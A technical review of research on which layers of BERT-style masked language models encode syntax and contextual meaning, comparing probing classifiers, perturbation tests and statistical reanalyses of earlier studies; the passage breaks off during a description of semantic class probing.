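# Which layers of masked language models encode contextual meaning: evidence from perturbing the context

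## How a masked language model represents words, and how a layer can be tested

A masked language model is a neural network that predicts hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. The best-known example is *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), and RoBERTa and several later models share its basic design. The network represents each word of a sentence as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and recomputes that vector at each of its layers, which are a stack of similar processing blocks. The vector at a given layer is the word's representation there. It depends on little except the word itself at the bottom of the stack, but further up it also depends on the rest of the sentence, a process researchers call contextualization.

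Researchers have used two methods to find which layers encode a word's meaning in its particular sentence. Several studies from 2019 trained classifiers on the layers and located syntax in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones. Other researchers altered or removed the surrounding words and measured how the vectors in each layer changed. The results of the two methods do not always agree, partly because they measure different things.

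### One sentence through BERT-base

Devlin and Chang (2018) explained BERT in *Open Sourcing BERT* with the sentence "I accessed the bank account". The model first splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole and rarer ones are split into several pieces, so getting one vector per word requires combining the vectors of its pieces. Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) average these vectors in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*.

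Each piece then gets an input embedding, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the piece, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text (BERT can take a pair). The piece vector for "bank" is the same in "bank account" and "bank of the river". The position vector may differ, so the sums match only when "bank" is in the same position in both sentences. Neither sum contains any information about the neighbouring words.

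In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, these vectors have 768 numbers and pass through 12 layers. Each layer begins with self-attention. It multiplies every vector by learned matrices to produce a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and for the word at position $i$ it computes

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

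where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one over all positions $j$, so $z_i$ is a weighted average of the values of every piece in the sentence, the word itself included. If the weight from "bank" to "account" is large, much of the new vector for "bank" comes from "account". BERT-base runs twelve such computations side by side in each layer, with different matrices, and joins the results.

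A feed-forward step then expands each vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. It processes each position separately, so one word can affect another only through attention.

Residual connections around both steps add each step's input to its output. A layer therefore adds to the vector it receives, and much of the information about the original word can remain at the top layer. Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024), in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, report a measurement consistent with this. They compared words inside BERT with their own context-free embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.521 for the layers' outputs and 0.008 for the output of self-attention alone, and they suggest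 the residual connections as a reason for the difference.

So from layer 1 on, "bank" can differ between the account and the river, because attention has mixed in its neighbours. The architecture guarantees no more than that. How far the vectors do differ, and whether the difference has anything to do with sense, only experiments can settle. Layer 1 has just the neighbours' context-free vectors to draw on, while layer 2 draws on vectors that have already taken in something of the sentence, and so on up the stack. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) includes a plot of BERT's vectors for "bank" in its various senses, from sentences about guns along a river bank to sentences about deposits. (The sense labels in such data are rough. A man who "laughed all the way to the bank" counts as a case of a bank building.)

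A small classifier above layer 12, the output layer, turns a vector into a probability for each piece in the vocabulary. During training, the model has to predict the original pieces at a random 15% of positions. A mask marker replaces 80% of these pieces, a random piece replaces 10%, and the remaining 10% stay unchanged. Devlin and colleagues mixed the cases because the mask marker never appears in the texts the model is later used on. The model was also trained to tell whether one passage really follows another. The training text consisted of 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia.

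BERT predicts words from the context on both sides, unlike left-to-right models, which must represent "bank" in "I accessed the bank account" using "I accessed the" but not "account". Prediction also makes the top layers harder to interpret, because they have to produce the predicted word as well as represent the input word. However, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020) reports that the output layer can reconstruct the input text to a fair degree from any layer's vectors, although pre-training only gave it vectors from the last layer, layer 12.

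### Changing the context, or training a probe

A perturbation test runs the model twice. In the first run, the experimenter feeds in the original sentence and records the target word's vector at layer $l$, written $h_l$. In the second, the experimenter keeps the target word but shuffles, masks, or replaces the words around it, and records the new vector, $h'_l$. The sensitivity of layer $l$ is the distance $d(h_l, h'_l)$, averaged over many sentences. Some tests compare vectors for whole phrases or sentences in the same way.

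This requires no labels and no training, but it does require a choice of distance. Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, take the squared differences between all the numbers in the two sets of vectors and divide the total by the number of words $T$:

$$d(H, \tilde H) = \lVert H - \tilde H \rVert^2 / T$$

In one test, they take the sentence "they watched a film this afternoon", replace the words before "a film" with one mask and the words after it with another, and measure how far the vectors for "a film" move. They expect the vectors for a real phrase to move less than those for an arbitrary string of words, and they use these distances to build parse trees without training a parser.

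Alleman and colleagues move words around, then put the resulting vectors back into the original order so that they compare each word with itself. They rescale every dimension to mean 0 and variance 1 and divide the distance by $\sqrt{Td}$, where $d$ is now the length of a vector. If the new vectors were unrelated to the old ones, each of the $Td$ differences would have variance 2, and the distance would be near $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Some correction of this kind is necessary to compare layers, because in some layers the vectors of even unrelated words point in similar directions (anisotropy), which shrinks distances based on angle. In models with random, untrained weights, Alleman and colleagues found the same distortion at every layer, so the trends they report in trained models come from training, not the architecture.

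A perturbation usually disturbs several things at once. Shuffling a sentence changes word positions, breaks up phrases and damages the meaning, and the distance between a word's representations before and after the shuffle reflects all three effects. The difference between the distances produced by two matched changes is often more informative. For example, one change can swap two phrases while the other swaps two strings of the same lengths that are not phrases.

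A probe starts from a label instead. The experimenter runs labelled sentences through the model, collects the vectors at layer $l$, and trains a small classifier to predict the label $y$ from the vector alone. The simplest kind is linear:

$$p(y \mid h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_l + b)$$

This training changes only $W$ and $b$, while the model's own weights stay frozen. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) point out in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that the network could otherwise rearrange its representations to suit the task. Accuracy on new examples then measures how decodable the property is at layer $l$, and the experimenter repeats the test for the other layers. Vijayakumar and colleagues did this with sentences such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", where the probe must classify whether "newspaper" means the company or the printed copy.

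Such scores mean little without a baseline. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, averaged BERT's vectors for each sense of a word and assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 71.1 out of 100, only 6.3 points above the 64.8 scored by always guessing the most common sense.

### Sensitivity, decodability and use

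Papers in this area tend to conflate three claims, none of which implies the others: that a layer is sensitive to context, that a property can be decoded from the layer, and that the model uses the property to make its predictions.

A word's vector can be sensitive to context even when the word's meaning stays the same. Putting "yesterday" in front of "I accessed the bank account" does not change what "bank" means, but it changes the vector for "bank" as early as layer 0, because the word has moved one place to the right. A property can also be decodable without any use of context. Tenney and colleagues report that a probe predicts 89% of part-of-speech tags correctly at layer 0, before any word has affected any other, presumably because most English words have one usual part of speech. A probe for grammatical category may therefore succeed just by identifying the word, a problem that *Beyond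 Decodability* (2026) sets out in detail. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a partial check, which is to train the same probe on a control task as well and count only the difference between the two scores.

It is harder to establish that the model uses the information a probe finds. The probe is added after the model has finished training, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this disconnect as a main limitation of the method. Later layers may never use what the probe found, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its review of the field. To find out whether they do, researchers have to alter the representation and see how the output changes. The experiments that Belinkov surveys reached different conclusions. In 2018 one team used a probe to adjust a model's representations and concluded that probes can identify features the model uses.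 In 2021 Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech, used projection to remove from the vectors what the probes had found, and repeated this until little remained. They concluded that probes do not always identify features the model uses.

In other kinds of network, the information a probe can recover from a layer can differ widely from the information the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tests vision models that count objects in an image. Probes easily recovered the count from certain last-layer vectors, yet replacing those vectors did not change the model's answer. Replacing middle-layer vectors did change it, though probes could recover little of the count from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model, using a probe for true and false statements. Deleting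 features that affected both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of outputs. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Those percentages do not carry over to BERT, but BERT, too, may not use what a probe can recover. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises treating probe results as hypotheses about what a model uses, which seems right for BERT's layers as well.

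Perturbation tests avoid part of this problem. If the experimenter changes the context and the vector changes, the context caused that change, which a probe cannot establish. It is still unclear whether the final prediction depends on the change. Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, tried to connect layers with behaviour. They compared the layers at which a probe recovers a sentence's main structure when BERT prefers the correct verb form and when it does not, and found that those layers differed. This is closer to evidence that the model uses the structure, but it is still a correlation, and for BERT-base the comparison includes only 16 failures in 1,000 cases.

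### What the studies count as syntax and as meaning

Much of the case for "syntax low, meaning high" rests on ten tasks that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) designed for sentence vectors in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) later ran them on every layer of BERT in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* Two of the tasks test surface facts, namely the length of the sentence and which of 1,000 words it contains. The other eight are labelled syntactic or semantic, and those labels are in dispute.

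| Task | What the probe has to tell | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram shift | Whether two adjacent words have swapped places ("What you are doing out there?") | Syntactic |
| Tree depth | How deep the parse tree goes, from 5 to 12 levels | Syntactic |
| Top constituents | Which sequence of phrases makes up the sentence | Syntactic |
| Tense | Whether the main verb is present or past | Semantic |
| Subject number | Whether the main subject is singular or plural | Semantic |
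| Object number | Whether the direct object is singular or plural | Semantic |
| Odd man out | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original ("spoonful" for "ploy") | Semantic |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | Semantic |

Tense and number look odd in the semantic group, since English usually marks them with word endings. Conneau and colleagues argued that a model which treats words as unanalysed units has no access to the endings and must rely on what the sentence denotes, for instance whether the event lies in the past. They also conceded that the boundary was "somewhat arbitrary". Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, accept a reviewer's objection that tense and number are arguably syntactic or morphological. Reclassifying them would remove three of the five semantic tasks. The tense task also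 has another weakness. In 95.2% of its test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can do well without locating the main verb.

None of the ten tasks requires identifying the sense of a particular word. The eight tasks that Tenney and colleagues used come somewhat closer to doing so. They include labeling parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), and the types of named entities. In a sentence about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probe has to label "toronto" as a team and not a city, which can be determined only from the context.

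### Which layer is layer 0

In this report, layer 0 is the input embeddings and layer 1 is the output of the first block, so the blocks of BERT-base are layers 1 to 12. Layers 1–4 are the lower layers, 5–8 the middle and 9–12 the upper. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, numbers the layers this way because layer 0 contains no context and is a useful baseline. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) uses the same numbering.

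Others number the first block 0. Vijayakumar and colleagues number the blocks 0 to 11 but also call the context-free embeddings layer 0 in the same paper. The instructions for Hewitt and Manning's *structural-probes* (2019), the code for a probe that recovers parse trees, number BERT-base's layers 0 to 11 in one place and 1 to 12 in another. A shift of one matters most at the boundaries between lower, middle and upper layers. In BERT-base, "layer 8" in a count from zero is the ninth block, which is an upper layer rather than a middle one. This report therefore adds one to block numbers from papers that count from zero. BERT-large has 24 layers, so its lower third ends at layer 8.

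## The classifier studies that placed syntax below meaning, and their reanalysis

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah trained a separate probe on each of BERT-base's 12 layers for each of the ten sentence tasks. They concluded that BERT holds surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Tenney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year, using different tasks and the 24-layer BERT-large. This order soon became widely accepted in the field. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reviews these and other layer-by-layer experiments and finds that they broadly agree. But Niu and colleagues ran statistical tests on both teams' published results and found much weaker support for the part of the order that concerns meaning than was commonly believed.

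### Ten sentence tasks on BERT-base

The table shows the layer at which Jawahar and colleagues' probe scored highest on each task. The last column shows an alternative from Niu and colleagues, who assigned each task a different layer and chose the assignment with the highest product of accuracies.

| Task | Label | Best layer | Layer if no two tasks share one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 3 |
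| Word content | Surface | 4 | 4 |
| Tree depth | Syntactic | 6 | 6 |
| Top constituents | Syntactic | 7 | 8 |
| Bigram shift | Syntactic | 9 | 11 |
| Subject number | Semantic | 6 | 9 |
| Object number | Semantic | 7 | 7 |
| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 5 |
| Coordination inversion | Semantic | 9 | 10 |
| Odd man out | Semantic | 12 | 12 |

The surface tasks do peak earliest, but all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9. Only the odd-man-out task, in which the probe has to detect a randomly substituted word, peaks at a higher layer.

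Niu and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the tasks' best layers fit the claimed order. The statistic compares tasks two at a time. A pair counts in favour of the order if the task from the later stage has the higher best layer, and against it if that task has the lower one. The difference between the two counts is then divided by a term that corrects for ties. Values near 1 mean close agreement and values near 0 mean none. For all ten tasks $\tau$ is 0.596, but it falls to 0.269 without the two surface tasks.

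The table shows why. In the 15 pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, the semantic task peaks higher 8 times, lower 3 times and at the same layer 4 times. Three of the 8 pairs where it peaks higher involve the odd man out task. When every task has its own layer, the semantic task is higher in 8 pairs and lower in 7, and $\tau$ is 0.049.

These figures keep the original labels, including the semantic label for tense and number that Niu and colleagues consider doubtful. If tense, subject number and object number count as syntactic, only odd man out and coordination inversion remain semantic. The semantic task then peaks at a higher layer in 10 of 12 pairs and ties in the other 2, and $\tau$ rises from 0.269 to about 0.60. Accepting the objection to the labels therefore strengthens the evidence that syntax sits below meaning, but the support is thin because it rests on two semantic tasks.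 If each task peaked at a different layer, labelling two of the eight tasks semantic at random would fit that order at least as well in 2 of 28 cases.

The best layer is also an unstable statistic. The tense probe is most accurate at layer 9, but its accuracies at layer 6, in the middle third, and layer 11, in the upper third, differ by only 0.3 percentage points. With differences this small, retraining the probe from a different random start could plausibly change which layer scores highest.

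### Eight edge-probing tasks on BERT-large

Tenney and colleagues used edge probing, a method that gives the classifier only the vectors for one or two stretches of text in a sentence. To label the role of "toronto" in "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifier receives the vectors for "smoked" and "toronto", so it can use information from "playoffs" only if those two vectors already contain it.

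They did not want to probe one layer at a time, because the information for a task may lie across several layers. Instead, the classifier for task $t$ receives a weighted sum of a word's vectors from all layers, known as a scalar mix:

$$h_{i,t} = \gamma_t \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_t^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_t = \mathrm{softmax}(a_t)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for word $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\gamma_t$ scales the whole sum. The weights $s_t^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to one. Training fits them together with the classifier, so a large weight suggests that the layer is useful for the task. The centre of gravity summarises the weights as an average layer:

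$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_t^{(\ell)}$$

The weights show which layers the classifier relies on when it has them all, but not how many layers it needs. For that, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of cumulative probes. The probe $P_t^{(0)}$ sees only the input embeddings, $P_t^{(1)}$ mixes layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. The differential score is the improvement from one more layer, measured in F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels found:

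$$\Delta_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P_t^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P_t^{(\ell-1)})$$

The average of the layer numbers, weighted by these improvements, is the expected layer:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta_t^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_t^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose a model has three layers above the embeddings, and its cumulative probes score 60, 80, 85 and 90. The gains are 20, 5 and 5, so the expected layer is $(1 \cdot 20 + 2 \cdot 5 + 3 \cdot 5)/30 = 1.5$. If the full probe learns weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for layers 0 to 3, the centre of gravity is $0.1 + 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.3$. Most of the improvement comes at layer 1, but the classifier draws mostly on layer 3, presumably because layer 3 retains what layer 1 added and contains more.

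Both averages can mislead. If the classifier finds every layer of BERT-large equally useful, each of the 25 weights is 1/25, and the centre of gravity is

$$\frac{0 + 1 + \dots + 24}{25} = \frac{300}{25} = 12$$

A task with no location therefore gets the same score as a task located entirely at layer 12, or one split evenly between layers 2 and 22. The expected layer has the same weakness, since equal gains from all 24 layers give 12.5. Tenney and colleagues guarded against this by also reporting how far each set of weights departs from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. With 25 layers, it ranges from 0 for uniform weights to $\ln 25 \approx 3.2$ when a single layer has all the weight.

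On both averages, parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents (the phrases of a sentence), dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base gave the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth. For syntactic tasks, the weights tended to concentrate on a few layers. For the two most semantic tasks, proto-roles (properties such as whether a participant acts deliberately) and relations between nouns, the weights were close to uniform and the gains came gradually across nearly all layers.

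The evidence on named entities is mixed. Many could be classified by layer 1, which gives the task a low expected layer, but scores kept improving into the upper layers, and the mixing weights slightly favoured the top layers. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the late gains come from finer distinctions, such as telling an organisation from a country or city.

For many tasks, the largest gains came at layers 1–7, in the lower third of the network, while the mixing weights concentrated at layers 9–20. The two measures therefore place the same information in different parts of the network. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many labels from simple statistics and only the harder cases need more layers. They also observed that the highest weights tend to fall on, or just after, the last layers that still improve the score. The weights therefore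 better indicate where a property is most complete than where it first appears.

Tenney and colleagues then traced individual sentences through BERT-base. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the lower-layer probes label "toronto" as a place. After the semantic-role probes identify "toronto" as the thing being smoked, the entity label changes to an organisation, the team. In a sentence that begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first label "today" as a date and later label "china today" as the name of a broadcaster. Here a decision about meaning comes before a supposedly simpler one, so they claim only that the pipeline order holds on average.

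The Toronto sentence is the closest this study comes to examining a word's meaning in context, but it is limited evidence. The experimenters looked for sentences in which the probes' predictions were uncertain for more than one label, so the examples are not typical. The probes for roles and for entities are also separate classifiers, so a change in the role prediction one layer before the entity prediction does not establish that BERT used the role to work out the entity.

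### Which of Tenney's claims survive

Niu and colleagues also tested these averages by correlating them with the eight tasks' positions in the traditional order. The centre of gravity correlates only weakly ($r = 0.319$, $p = 0.44$), which is no evidence of an order with just eight data points. The expected layer correlates very strongly ($r = 0.933$, $p = 0.0005$).

The second result is less decisive than it looks, because how evenly a task's gains are spread over the layers predicts its position in the order almost as well. The divergence of the differential scores from uniform correlates with the order at $r = -0.869$, so tasks later in the pipeline tend to have flatter gains. Niu and colleagues also note that every task's differential score peaks in the first four layers, and six of the eight peak at layer 1. With peaks that low, the gains can only spread upwards, which raises the expected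 layer. A high expected layer may therefore mean that BERT resolves the task late, or just that the gains are small and spread across all the layers.

To avoid averaging layer numbers, they ranked the 24 layers by the size of their gain and measured how closely that ranking matched the order of the layers. A value of 1 would mean that the gains shrink steadily from bottom to top. Parts of speech scored 0.659, coreference 0.428, semantic roles 0.333 and relations 0.261. The more semantic tasks tend to have lower values, and the correlation between these values and the pipeline order is $r = -0.793$. But no task has a negative value, so the larger gains tend to come in the lower layers even for relations.

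They also object that layer numbers are ordinal and that averaging them is a statistical fallacy. This seems too strict, because layer numbers count steps of computation, and an average number of steps makes sense as long as the gains cluster around it. In the semantic tasks, however, the gains do not cluster around the average.

Three of Tenney and colleagues' findings hold up: gains on syntactic tasks come in earlier layers on average than gains on semantic ones, syntactic information is more concentrated, and individual sentences can depart from the average order. The reanalysis does not support the popular claim that BERT keeps meaning in its upper layers. Niu and colleagues find the data equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

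### GridLoc: letting the probe choose words as well as layers

The scalar mix learns one set of layer weights per task and applies it to every sentence. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that can weight the layers differently for each sentence and also weights the words. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the vectors in order and gives every word an attention weight. GridLoc averages the word vectors with these weights, which leaves one vector $\hat{H}^{(\ell)}$ per layer, and then weights the layers:

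$$A^{\text{layer}} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(w_{\text{layer}} \cdot \hat{H}^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad \tilde{H} = \sum_{\ell} A^{\text{layer}}_{\ell}\, \hat{H}^{(\ell)}$$

A classifier predicts the label from $\tilde{H}$. The experimenters then read off which layers and words received the most weight.

They ran GridLoc on the ten sentence tasks with BERT-base, using 20 random seeds and 30 rounds of training per seed, so each task yielded 600 top-scoring layers. Kendall's $\tau$ with the pipeline order was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 for the syntactic and semantic tasks alone. Jawahar and colleagues' results show a similar pattern with a different kind of probe. Using 600 values per task makes the result less dependent on luck in training, but there are still only ten tasks, with the same disputed labels. The calculation also includes early training rounds, when the weights may not have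 settled. In one run on the odd-man-out task, they took about 15 rounds to settle.

The top layer varied from sentence to sentence. Its standard deviation was above one layer for six of the ten tasks, and ranged from 0.58 layers for tree depth to 2.36 for tense. A single "best layer" for tense is therefore an average over sentences whose top layers differ by several layers. Some of the variation comes from the probe rather than from BERT, since the standard deviation for bigram shift was 2.16 layers with one random seed and 0.78 with another.

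GridLoc's attention to words was much steadier. For nine of the ten tasks, it attended to the same position at almost every layer, and that position usually made linguistic sense: the verb or its ending for tense, the subject noun for subject number, the conjunction for coordination inversion and the replaced word for odd man out. For these tasks, the evidence for which word carries the information is stronger than the evidence for which layer does.

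Tree depth was the exception, with the probe attending to prepositions mostly in the lower layers (3.2 on average) and to nouns in the middle ones (7.3). Niu and colleagues admit that they do not know how this helps to predict tree depth. But it does mean that different parts of speech, which supposedly belong to the same stage of the pipeline, can matter at quite different layers.

### Where the information first appears

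If BERT worked like a pipeline, the natural place for a property would be the layer that adds it, not the layer where a probe reads it best. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured this directly. They trained one probe on layer $\ell-1$ and another on layers $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ joined together, and took the difference in accuracy:

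$$g_\ell = \mathrm{Acc}\left([h^{(\ell)}; h^{(\ell-1)}]\right) - \mathrm{Acc}\left(h^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

Joining the layers matters because a layer may lose old information while adding new information, and comparing the two accuracies would then understate the gain. Dividing each positive gain by the sum of all positive gains gives each layer's share of the total.

They compared two pairs of tasks. In one pair, the probe predicts the part of speech of words with their usual tag or of words with an unusual one, such as "book" used as a verb. In the other, it predicts the position of a word's parent or grandparent in the dependency tree. They expected unusual tags and grandparents to emerge in later layers, because predicting them seems to require more context. They tested seven monolingual BERT models.

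Accuracy peaks later for unusual tags than for usual ones, at layer 6.1 on average compared with 3.6. But the largest gain in new information comes earlier for unusual tags, at layer 1.3 on average compared with 2.1. In the English model, layers 1–3 supply 75% of the total gain for unusual tags, although accuracy does not peak until layer 7. This bears directly on contextual meaning, because a probe cannot classify an unusually used word from the word alone, and most of the useful information is added as soon as attention first mixes in the neighbouring words.

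Parents and grandparents fit the expected order better. On average, the first three layers contribute 67% of the gain for parents and 61% for grandparents, though the layer with the largest single gain is about the same for both. Because the gains come early, Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the most helpful features are fairly shallow.

The results varied across models, with accuracy on unusual tags peaking at layer 4 in the Finnish model and at layer 11 in the German one. The experiment cannot explain this variation because the models differ in both language and training data, but the variation is a reason not to generalize a layer number from English BERT to all masked language models. Kunz and Kuhlmann also note that their measure is limited because residual connections can carry information past a layer, and the return of a property that had faded would count as a gain.

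*What's so special about BERT's layers?* offers more support for the order. It applied the scalar mix to a Dutch model, BERTje, and to multilingual BERT, using four tasks on six Dutch datasets. Both models roughly reproduced the English order. The weights usually peaked at layers 5–9 and then fell, and they always peaked earlier in the multilingual model than in BERTje.

The same study's part-of-speech tagging results complicate this picture. The experimenters trained a probe on each of the 13 layers of both models, and for 85% of the test words, all 26 probes chose the right tag. For the remaining 1,720 words, the effect of layer depth on accuracy varied by part of speech. Scores for closed classes such as pronouns rose for about six layers and then held steady. Scores for nouns levelled off quickly, while those for verbs went on improving for longer. Adjectives and adverbs became harder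 to identify in the later layers, where the probes also confused nouns with adjectives more often. The probes tagged the Dutch word "maar" ("but") correctly at BERTje's lowest and highest layers and incorrectly at layers 4, 5 and 10.

The study's explanation is that the upper layers keep the content of a word, which is needed for BERT's final prediction, and lose grammatical distinctions that are not. That would fit the view that meaning is encoded in the upper layers, but the tagging results only show that grammatical information becomes harder to read, not what replaces it.

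### Control tasks, and newer models

In all these studies, a probe with enough capacity can learn the task from its training examples instead of reading the answer off the representation. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same for all occurrences, so "bank" might always be class 7 and "river" always class 2. Because the labels have no linguistic content, a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, and a high value suggests that the probe uses more than the identity of the word. A more radical objection, from information theory, is that no layer can contain information that was not in the input sentence.

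Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied this check to BERT and to a range of newer models. Their probes predicted a word's lemma (the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). The table gives their results for linear probes on BERT-base in English, with accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Depth in the stack | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
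|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, accuracy | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Inflection, selectivity | 34.8 | 48.6 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Lemma, accuracy | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Lemma, selectivity | 9.4 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 |

The inflection probe is most accurate in the middle of the stack but most selective at the top. The difference comes from the control task, where accuracy (the first row minus the second) falls from about 59% at the bottom to 34% at the top. The lemma results suggest that this happens because the word itself becomes harder to read with depth, which makes random labels harder to memorise. Selectivity therefore rises towards the top, even though the inflection probe is slightly less accurate there than in the middle. Control tasks are a good guard against over-reading a single score, but they are not a neutral way to rank layers.

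Accuracy for inflection hardly changes with depth, which agrees with the flat scores on the tense task. Tasks on tense and number made up three of the five behind the claim that meaning is encoded in the higher layers, yet in BERT-base a linear probe can recover inflection well at any depth. The decline in accuracy for lemmas is consistent with contextualization, but it doesn't show whether contextual meaning or something else replaces the word's identity.

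Different versions of Li and Subramani's paper support different conclusions. The October 2025 version, *Echoes of BERT*, covers eight English tasks and reports the old order across 25 models. The published version, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which appeared at the ACL conference in July, also covers 25 models but tests only lexical identity and inflection, in six languages. It finds that inflection is decodable throughout and that lexical identity fades with depth. Neither finding is evidence that syntax comes below meaning, so only the October version supports the claim that newer models keep the order. Most of the models are left-to-right, and only three (BERT-base, BERT-large and DeBERTa-v3-large) have BERT's encoder-only design.

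### Reconstructing the vector from its features

Control tasks also cannot settle which of two correlated properties a layer represents, or which of them shapes the vector more. In *Beyond Decodability*, from May 2026, Shen, Bentum and colleagues turn the probe around for this purpose. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that takes known features of a word and predicts the model's vector for it. The score is the share of variance that the regression fails to explain:

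$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

where $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared errors and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ the total variation in the vectors. The experimenters then remove one group of features, fit the regression again and see how much $UV$ rises. Suppose it is 0.40 with all features, 0.45 without syntax and 0.60 without the lexical features. Syntax would then add 0.05 beyond what the other features explain and the lexicon 0.15, on the same scale. Two decoding accuracies, such as 97% for part of speech and 80% for coreference, do not allow such a comparison, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of labels.

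Shen and colleagues report that syntactic and lexical features contribute independently. However, part of the syntactic contribution may not reflect syntax. The syntactic features include the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, along with the word's part of speech and place in the parse tree, and BERT's input embeddings already contain position. The lexical features are fastText vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector whatever its sense. Any information in BERT's representation that distinguishes a word's senses is therefore left in the unexplained variance, unless it correlates with the syntactic features.

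## Classifiers trained on each layer while the context is restricted

A probe's score on vectors from whole sentences reflects both what a layer retains about the word itself and what it has taken from the surrounding text. Experimenters can separate the two by cutting or masking the context before the model runs. If the score stays the same, the probe was relying on the word alone. Two large studies do this, one for kinds of meaning in English and the other for grammatical features in 42 languages.

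### Semantic classes at each layer of BERT-base

In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) probed BERT-base for 34 semantic classes, such as person, location, food and programming language. "Apple" is an organization in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy", so a probe needs the context to choose between the classes. The researchers preferred these classes to dictionary senses, which critics consider too fine-grained.

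The examples come from Wiki-PSE, a copy of English Wikipedia with class labels on more than 17 million words. Some pairs of a word and a class are extremely common ("France" as a location occurs 98,582 times), so Zhao and colleagues used at most 100 contexts for each pair. The training set has 35,399 words, 62,184 word-class pairs and about 2.2 million contexts. The test set is larger, with 44,250 words, 77,706 pairs and about 2.7 million contexts, and the development set has another 8,850 words.

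The experiment used 34 probes at each layer, one per class, each with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units. A word-class pair counts as correct if the probe classifies at least half of the pair's contexts correctly. "Airheads" is a film in 47 contexts and a candy in others, so 24 correct answers are enough for the film. The final score is F1 over all pairs. This rule stops frequent words from dominating, but it also makes the score coarse. Raising a pair's share of correct contexts from 45% to 55% turns a failure into a success, whereas raising it from 55% to 95% doesn't change the score. Some of the levelling-off in the upper layers could come from this rule.

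Although there are 34 classes, people, places and organizations make up 62% of the test pairs, so the score mostly reflects how well the probe identifies types of named things. The average test word has only 1.8 classes, so many words have just one, and a probe may be able to classify those without context.

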